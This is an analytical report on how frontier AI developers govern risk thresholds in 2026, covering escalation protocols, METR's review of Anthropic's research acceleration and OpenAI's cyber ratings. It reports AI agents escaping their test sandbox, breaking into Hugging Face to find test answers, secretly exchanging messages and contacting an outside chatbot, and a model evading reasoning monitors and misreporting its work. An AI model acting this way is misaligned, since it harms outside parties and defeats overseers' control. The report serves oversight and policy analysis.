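| Decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | The councils approve the plan; no individual named |
| Who can object | The board, which can reverse a decision | Board and Trust, told before the decision took effect (version 2.2) | No body outside management named |
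| Deadline | None for the group or for leadership | 30 days to publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model | None stated for the councils |

### Where the paths leave room for discretion

The lack of deadlines is the simplest gap to close. OpenAI has a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly, in which the chair of the advisory group is supposed to coordinate an immediate reaction with leadership. But the framework sets no deadline for this and does not specify what happens to the model in the meantime.

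The responses are also partly unspecified. OpenAI itself specifies the safeguards that would end a halt at the Critical level, so it controls when the halt ends. For models at the High level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently". A filter that stops 90 per cent of dangerous requests lets through ten times as many as one that stops 99 per cent, and the advisory group could accept either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that the framework is not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.

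Executives need some power to overrule advice, because the evidence is often poor and a committee can be wrong. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. A company that acted on such a number without anyone's judgement could stop a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue.

An executive who overrules advice should have to explain why to someone she did not appoint. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and to publish its own reasoning for major deployments. If leadership rejected the group's advice about a model that only staff were using, the public might never learn of it, and the board might learn of it late. If the executive had to send the board committee a written explanation before acting, it would take her a few hours and give her a reason to read the advice carefully.

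### Owner, oversight and audit

Companies in older industries usually give these jobs to people with different interests. The manager who runs an activity is responsible for keeping its risk within agreed limits. Risk specialists advise that manager and challenge the manager's reasoning. The board oversees both. Internal auditors check whether everyone followed the procedure, and they report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, calls this the Three Lines Model.

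At OpenAI, the chief executive owns the risk, an advisory group challenges the chief executive's decisions, and a board committee oversees the process. The chief executive also appoints the group's members, which weakens their challenge. At Anthropic, the officer who made the decisions under version 2.2 also heard complaints about the process. Google DeepMind's councils have more formal power over the response, but it is harder to say who owns the risk, because no particular person has to answer for a decision that any of three councils could have made.

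An audit of these decisions would check the records to establish when the team first saw the result, when the chief executive heard, what the reviewers advised and whether the promised safeguards were working on the day of release. OpenAI's framework requires regular outside audits of its security controls, but it makes outside evaluation of capabilities optional and does not provide for an independent audit of the company's decision-making. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy went further and provided for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company had kept its main procedural promises.

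#### What OpenAI's outside assessors can see

The four groups that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 will do a little of this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. These are technical questions, and none of the four has been assigned to check how executives reached a decision.

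The four assessors also have limited access to people. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

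The restriction on conversations matters more for an audit of decisions than for a test of a model. An assessor with a copy of the model can repeat an experiment, but to find out what happened in an unrecorded meeting, she would need to ask the people who were there. Some of them might speak freely only if their managers did not know about the conversation.

### An illustrative protocol with three levels

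The following protocol is an invented example. It sets a deadline for every level and a default that applies if nobody decides in time.

| Level | Trigger | Who must be told | Deadline | Default if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inform | The top of the interval around a score passes the alert threshold, or several indicators are just below theirs | Head of safety; the board committee in its monthly summary | Told within one day; reply within five working days | The deeper study starts, and the case moves to level 2 |
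| 2. Convene | The best estimate passes the alert threshold while safeguards are unfinished, or the company cannot rule out that the model has reached the capability threshold | Chief executive and the heads of safety, security and research; the chair of the board committee gets a copy | Meeting within three days; decision by the last date on which the safeguards can still be ready in time | Work on the safeguards starts, and only the test team may use the model |
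| 3. Halt until decided | The evidence shows that the model has crossed the capability threshold without the required safeguards, or a model has escaped its test environment | Chief executive and board committee at the same time | The security officer on duty stops the work within an hour; chief executive decides within two days; board committee reviews within a week | The work stays stopped |

Defaults are necessary because a result passes through several people. If there are four handovers and each is independently on time in 90 per cent of cases, all four are on time in only 66 per cent (0.9⁴). Without a default, work in the other third of cases would continue as if no one had raised an alarm.

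At the invented company from the first section, the new model first scored 31 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 22 to 42. The top of that interval is above the alert threshold of 40 per cent, so under these levels the head of safety would have heard about the model before the week of elicitation began. The corrected score of 43 per cent would then have moved the case to level 2.

The chief executive convenes the meeting on day 3 and orders a two-week outside test, which will finish on day 17. The move to tighter storage still has to start by day 14 to finish by the time training ends. If she prefers to wait for the test results, the move starts by default on day 14. If the test is reassuring, she can cancel the move on day 17, and the company will have wasted three days of work. If the test confirms the danger, the weights will be in tighter storage when training ends.

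Level 3 has a stricter trigger because a halt is more disruptive. A benchmark score should activate it only after experts have checked the result and agreed that the model has crossed the capability threshold. If a model escapes, however, the company has to stop it before finding out what happened, so the officer on duty needs authority to act without permission. The officer also needs a guarantee that stopping work in good faith will not count against them if the alarm proves false. During a halt, the test team should still be able to run the model in isolation, because otherwise nobody could collect the evidence needed to end the halt.

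#### Which parts already exist

OpenAI has much of level 1 in place. Every covered model gets a Capabilities Report before deployment, though the framework sets no deadline for a reply. Level 2 resembles OpenAI's fast track, Google DeepMind's response plan and the urgent meeting that Anthropic's first policy provided for when a model had overshot a safety level.

For level 3, OpenAI's framework already contains a halt at the Critical level. The company has also automated part of the response to an escape. According to 日本時事新聞, if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, it alerts the security staff and stops the work automatically. If Control Room, the stopping system, itself fails, the output of frontier research models also stops.

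Defaults that apply when a manager fails to act are much rarer than defaults for machines. The nearest equivalent is in METR's template, under which smaller developers must halt if they miss the four-week deadline for confirming their security. OpenAI's framework has no such rule for a chief executive who has received a warning but not yet answered it. This is probably the easiest of the gaps to fill, since it only requires agreeing in advance what happens when the deadline passes, without better benchmarks or new technology.

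Defaults can also create bad incentives. An executive might let the deadline pass to avoid blame for the halt, or subordinates might delay a memo to force a halt. Frequent automatic restrictions would also push teams to keep their scores just below the trigger. The board committee should therefore see a quarterly count of how often each default took effect. If most cases end in a default, either the deadlines are too short or the executives are avoiding decisions, and the committee can ask them which.

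## Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which the company defines as a sustained doubling of the pace. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not yet reached this threshold. On 10 November it told prospective investors that it had. Between those dates METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and it estimated an acceleration so close to twofold that whether Anthropic had met the threshold depended on how one interpreted it.

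A doubling in a company's research pace can be relative to its pace in an earlier period or to what its pace would be today without AI. The company can measure both paces in the first comparison, but the difference includes gains from new staff and good ideas as well as from AI. The second comparison isolates AI's contribution, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would work today without Claude. Anthropic made the second comparison in its August report, while METR's main measurement used the first.

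### The February report and METR's review in May

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a review published on 8 May, METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that moves the result by five percentage points in a survey of 20 people.

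METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument addressed whether a model could fully automate research but overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then. By Amdahl's law, a company doubles its pace once AI removes half the time the work used to take, so people could still be doing a large part of the research when the danger began.

METR based its view that the risk was very low on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. An executive who approved the report in February would therefore have been right, but could not have known that from the report. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

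### August and September: faster, but short of double

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then the company had revised its threshold for automated AI research and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release.

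Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says that Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. The company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, the date the report covered, was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low. But if the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, Anthropic's determination on 10 November came at least 118 days after the crossing. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, 118 days would bring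 as much progress as more than seven months did before.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained twofold acceleration. The card, which reports the model's test results, was published with the model on 22 September. It estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, thezvi reports, and the card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7 times.

### What METR could see

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That comes to about half a year of one person's work.

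Anthropic gave the team most of what it asked for. As thezvi quotes the summary of the data, it included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents had spent on them;
- the history of the company's efficiency gains in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and in reinforcement learning;
- headcount, and which members of staff were behind which advances;
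- computing power used for training in each field, and spending on AI agents over time;
- code output, staff surveys by team, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

The team also interviewed about 15 key staff and met frequently with two researchers who METR believed knew the most about this question at the company. The interviews excluded some sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it thought too sensitive to share.

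These records go well beyond what METR had for its May review, and they include several of the measures that Chan and colleagues proposed. METR could use headcount and compute data, along with benchmark scores, to check whether the company's progress was faster just because it had added staff and compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

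### Two slopes and a ratio

METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, Anthropic would have needed about two years to make the progress it made in one.

A ratio of two slopes is sensitive to errors in either. Suppose a company's index rose 10 points a year in the first period and 19 in the second, a ratio of 1.9. If the first slope should have been 13 because the company had an unusually slow start, the ratio drops to about 1.5, even though the recent models are the same. METR gives this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, since Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

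The corresponding figure for all developers is 1.4. Either a slow start at Anthropic or a real acceleration there that its rivals had not matched could explain the gap, but only the acceleration would mean that the company was near its threshold.

EconoTimes reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic passed the threshold some time ago. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval does not account for uncertainty about the method.

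Based on all its evidence, METR judged that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team disagreed about how to read the evidence. Its members had not expected substantial acceleration, partly because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evidence is slightly more credible because it shifted the views of people who had expected much less acceleration.

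The index may overstate or understate progress. It measures tasks with checkable answers, on which AI does best, and Anthropic may have tuned its models to such tasks. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a full-year average would partly hide. METR also had evidence that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### The chance that the pace had doubled

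The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of two, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, but it does allow a rough estimate of the probability. The calculation below is not METR's. It assumes that the uncertainty is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve.

The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.405 and 1.030. A 95 per cent interval on a normal curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 0.624 / 3.92, or about 0.16. If the curve is centred on METR's estimate of 1.9, the chance that the true ratio exceeds two is about 37 per cent. Centring it on 2.05, the middle of the interval on the logarithmic scale, raises the chance to 56 per cent.

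Neither figure includes the uncertainty about the method, but both are useful for comparing the burdens of proof that companies set themselves. With the same standard deviation, a company that acts only when it is 95 per cent sure that the pace has doubled has to wait for an estimate of about 2.6, while a company that acts unless it is 95 per cent sure that the pace has not doubled must act once the estimate reaches about 1.54.

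Anthropic's published estimates fell between those two values for most of the autumn. For a company required to act unless it could rule out a doubling, the Opus 5.5 card's estimate of 1.5 would have been borderline, and the Haiku 5.5 card's 1.7 would have required action. A company that waited for proof of a doubling would not have acted even on METR's figure of 1.9. Anthropic's statement that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration could therefore be true even if there was a fair chance of one.

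The word "sustained" causes further delay, much as the "several months" in OpenAI's self-improvement threshold does, and makes this threshold a lagging indicator too.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for that number, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

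If 80 per cent of the gain is attributed to AI, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.7 times the earlier pace, because the gain is 0.9 times that pace and 80 per cent of it is 0.72. METR did not publish this calculation either. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total ratio would have to be at least 2.25. Assuming a log-normal distribution, the chance of that is between 14 and 28 per cent.

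That calculation assumes AI gave no help in the earlier period, but Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude to write code in 2025. If AI was already making research 1.2 times as fast, the speed-up compared with no AI is now roughly 1.7 × 1.2, or 2.0. The 1.2 is invented, but a number of about that size is enough to bring the estimate back to the threshold.

The figures in circulation thus answer different questions.

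| Figure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 with growth before | Sensitive to the earlier slope; checkable tasks only |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | The pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | A judgement that rests largely on unpublished evidence |
| About 1.7 | The earlier pace with that pace plus AI's estimated share of the gain | The 80 per cent share is a guess |
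| Up to 12 | Staff members' own output with and without AI | Quick answers about individuals |

The last row comes from informal polls on Slack in October. The Indian Express gives 12 as the average speedup among people who used the strongest internal model, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. EconoTimes describes 12 as the top of the range. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. To work 12 times as fast, a person would have to hand over to AI the work that used to take 92 per cent of their time. Some programmers may have done so, but that does not shorten training runs.

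In interviews with METR, staff described a more moderate role for AI. They said it mostly helped researchers and seldom contributed anything fully on its own, and it had yet to carry out a major, high-impact model-training task independently. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

METR also saw no evidence that shortages of data, compute or new methods would stop progress within the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If the finding holds, executives would have to plan for a pace that keeps rising, which matters more to them than whether today's figure is 1.9 or 2.1.

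### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic left METR's main conclusions about risk intact but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

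Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also notes. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

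Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own.

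His second reason is a good one for withholding a training method, but a weaker one for withholding results that show the size of the acceleration without showing how to achieve it. For example, outsiders could recalculate the ratio from a table of monthly index scores, but a rival would learn little from it about training models.

### The determination in the prospectus

While METR did its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In October it filed the registration statement that American law requires before such a sale. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic warned in the filing's prospectus that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than the company could develop safety measures for them.

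Anthropic first warned in an amendment to the document that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold, then said in the amendment of 10 November that it had determined the threshold was met. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR had reached the same view from reading METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy.

The same amendment set a price range for shares worth up to $64.4 billion (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus. This gave Anthropic a reason to disclose a borderline case rather than wait for another quarter's data, as a company writing only for its own safety policy might be tempted to do. Whether this affected the timing is conjecture.

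According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released the day before, this model had not met the threshold. The two statements can both be true, because a system card covers one model, while the pace of research depends on everything the company uses, including internal models stronger than those it sells. METR's figure of 1.9 includes newer unreleased models, which is why it is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card, according to Infobae. The most likely explanation is that Mythos 5.2 did not take Anthropic over the threshold, though the company may have reasoned differently.

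Anyone who followed only the cards for released models would therefore have concluded on 9 November that Anthropic was still below its threshold. For this danger, a company needs a separate judgement on its research as a whole, with its own date and signatory. Anthropic's periodic risk reports can provide that judgement, though a jump may occur between two reports. If the determination of 10 November amounted to a finding that an internal model posed significantly greater risks, the policy required a separate analysis within 30 days, by 10 December.

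McCandlish had already made a similar promise on 5 November, saying that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy, together with new safety and security measures. To settle the questions METR's work left open, that analysis would have to state which comparison Anthropic used, how sure it had to be before declaring the threshold met, and when it thinks it crossed the threshold.

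### The decisions of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, the work of making models more capable.

The dates do not establish that these were a response to the determination twenty days earlier. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and McCandlish had promised new safety measures five days before the determination. Either could have led to the same announcement. The condition for ending the delay would be better evidence than the dates. The delay functions as part of a safety framework if pre-training can resume only once particular safeguards are working. If it resumes when the six weeks are over, the company has slowed down without saying what would make it safe to continue.

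According to Observer, Anthropic has commitments of $70.7 billion falling due in the year to 30 September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about $8 billion for every six weeks. The delay should cost the company far less than this, because it can use much of the hardware to serve customers or run other research in the meantime.

The delay also has a limited effect on the pace of progress. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at 1.9 times its old pace would still average about 1.7 times over the year. Some progress would continue, because Anthropic can keep designing the next run and improving existing models through reinforcement learning. The delay mainly gives Anthropic time to finish safeguards before a stronger model exists.

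The 14-day wait addresses the threshold more directly, because it applies to the use of new models inside the company, where the speed-up happens. It will slow research only slightly, since researchers can keep working with the old model. If a new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the previous one did, the company loses about 1.4 days of progress by waiting 14 days to use it. During the wait, staff can examine the new model before other teams depend on it. Two weeks is enough for most of the expert studies that the Frontier Model Forum describes, provided that the testers have the model from the first day and that a bad result can extend the wait.

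## OpenAI's cyber threshold in 2026

At the start of 2026, OpenAI had not released a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By September it was selling one it rated Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. In between, AI agents broke into another company during testing, and OpenAI paused part of its development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

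### What "High" and "Critical" mean

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant ...". A hardened target is a system whose owners have closed the usual ways in. Such attacks already happen, and a High model would make them cheaper and more frequent.

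A model reaches Critical if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit is a working way to use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies only a general goal. OpenAI fears that a single person with such a model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems.

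A High model needs safeguards against misuse and, before large-scale internal use, against misalignment. As with self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Specifying a standard is easier than meeting it, but OpenAI separately requires that safeguards keep the risk low during development. The definition of Critical gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened", so people can disagree about whether an attack counts.

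### February: High as a precaution

In December 2025 OpenAI was already assuming that new models could reach its High threshold, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). In February 2026 it treated a model as High for the first time, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution like its biology decision the year before.

Critics objected almost at once that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. The framework partly supports both sides. Its list of safeguards for High models includes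 protection against misalignment, with no condition about autonomy, but its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy. By July, OpenAI could no longer argue that its newest models lacked this autonomy, because agents running on them had worked unaided for days.

### July: the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to see what its models could do. Agents that were supposed to have no internet access got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's newest public model. Agents running on Sol also took part.

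The test probably contributed to the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those 198 may have no solution. The agents were meant to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. Agents in training first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity within days. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service by 8 July and restarted the tests. The agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July, but no OpenAI alert led to an investigation until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison,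 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they had already been cancelled.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. Almost everything known about the weeks before the break-in comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page independent analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Outsiders therefore can't check who knew what in May and June.

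Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly cut its research clusters off from the internet, paused work in which frontier models could run code, and quarantined the weights of the internal model. It decided case by case which work could restart.

### August: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a finding it had made the night before. It paused any Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Its monitoring rules for other strong models covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

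On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold. OpenAI also described a new rule for alarms. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's framework has no default of this kind for the company's executives.

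OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. But OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, which made the score weaker evidence for the rating. It therefore built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

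The expert-led tests were closer to the definition. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. Two kinds of software are a small sample when the definition requires "many" systems, but a large number of critical systems run on such software, so the rating seems reasonable.

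#### A release two days later

Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were already sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, it gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a variant for authorised security work, also only to approved users, as Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* describes.

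In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters to catch the requests Astra fails to refuse. OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this protection is getting weaker, since Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

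The order of events also meant that the halt rule never clearly applied. Until 1 September OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical, and when it confirmed the rating that day, it also announced that the safeguards were good enough. Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, which would have brought the rule into force two weeks sooner, but OpenAI's own post that day used the word "may". The 25 days after 7 August can be read as an early alert working as intended, since OpenAI used them to prepare. A company could also use such a period to delay a rating until it no longer has any consequences. The public record does not show when OpenAI's leadership first considered the evidence conclusive.

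### September: a second pause and a cancelled release

The new controls did not hold for long. The incident in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot came on 20 September, only 23 days after the large run restarted. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the trigger to 2 September, which is probably a slip.)

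After July, OpenAI left its training systems a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set its own agents to attack these services, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages to practise on. This is much stronger than the August controls, and OpenAI might have adopted it sooner if it had tested the outside connections before restarting training.

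OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Hale (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. OpenAI's stated reason was alignment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

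### The decisions side by side

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI has not said publicly who decided in each case, and nearly all of its statements about these decisions use "we". The people who spoke to reporters were Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes both on the August changes, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Glaese on the Critical rating.

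| Step in 2026 | Evidence | Who decided, as reported | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Precaution | OpenAI; no individual named | High safeguards, with a dispute about those against misalignment | About two months after OpenAI said it was planning for High models |
| 20 July: response to the break-in | Incident | OpenAI; board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review | Risky research work stopped; internal model quarantined | 55 days after agents first reached the internet, one day after the alert |
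| 7 August: Critical not ruled out for Astra | Test scores and expert judgement | OpenAI; no individual named | Astra work paused unless it met new security rules | A few days of tests, then one night |
| 18 August: training pauses announced | The July incident and the Astra results | OpenAI; Pachocki and Glaese spoke to reporters | Training for release paused; largest run on hold | Two weeks for the pause; largest run restarted on 28 August |
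| 1 September: Astra rated Critical | Benchmarks and expert-led attacks on hardened software | OpenAI; Glaese spoke to reporters | Release two days later, with limits on cyber functions | 25 days after the first finding |
| After 20 September: second pause | Incident in training | OpenAI; no individual named | Frontier training now has no internet access | At most 11 days |
| Late September: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Alignment result | OpenAI; no individual named | Release cancelled | About seven weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra |

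### Had a model already reached Critical in July?

On 25 July, two weeks before OpenAI announced its finding on Astra, Nolan reported that several AI safety experts thought the break-in had already crossed the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the internal model appeared to meet the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the definition led to the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

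OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition. It referred instead to its continuing review. In the 7 August announcement, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not mention the internal model that had done most of the damage.

The critics' case is strongest on the second route to Critical, which requires a new strategy, carried out from start to finish in pursuit of a general goal, but not flaws "of all severity levels". The agents' attack on Hugging Face came close to this. They had been given a test to solve, and nobody told them to attack the company. They chose the target themselves, planned the attack and carried it out over several days, using flaws unknown to the software's makers.

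OpenAI could answer that a company that hosts AI models may not count as a hardened target under the framework. Johnson conceded that the wording was vague and that the first route might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. Astra later showed something of that kind in OpenAI's expert-led tests.

The definition also leaves unclear whether "a model" means one agent or several working together. In the July attack, the agents pooled their work, which OpenAI says took them "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". If the definition covers only what one agent can do, the attack may not meet it. But then the definition would leave out how the harm came about, and an attacker could also run many agents together.

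A later test by the UK AI Security Institute gives some support to OpenAI's rating of Sol. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 runs that were not cut short.

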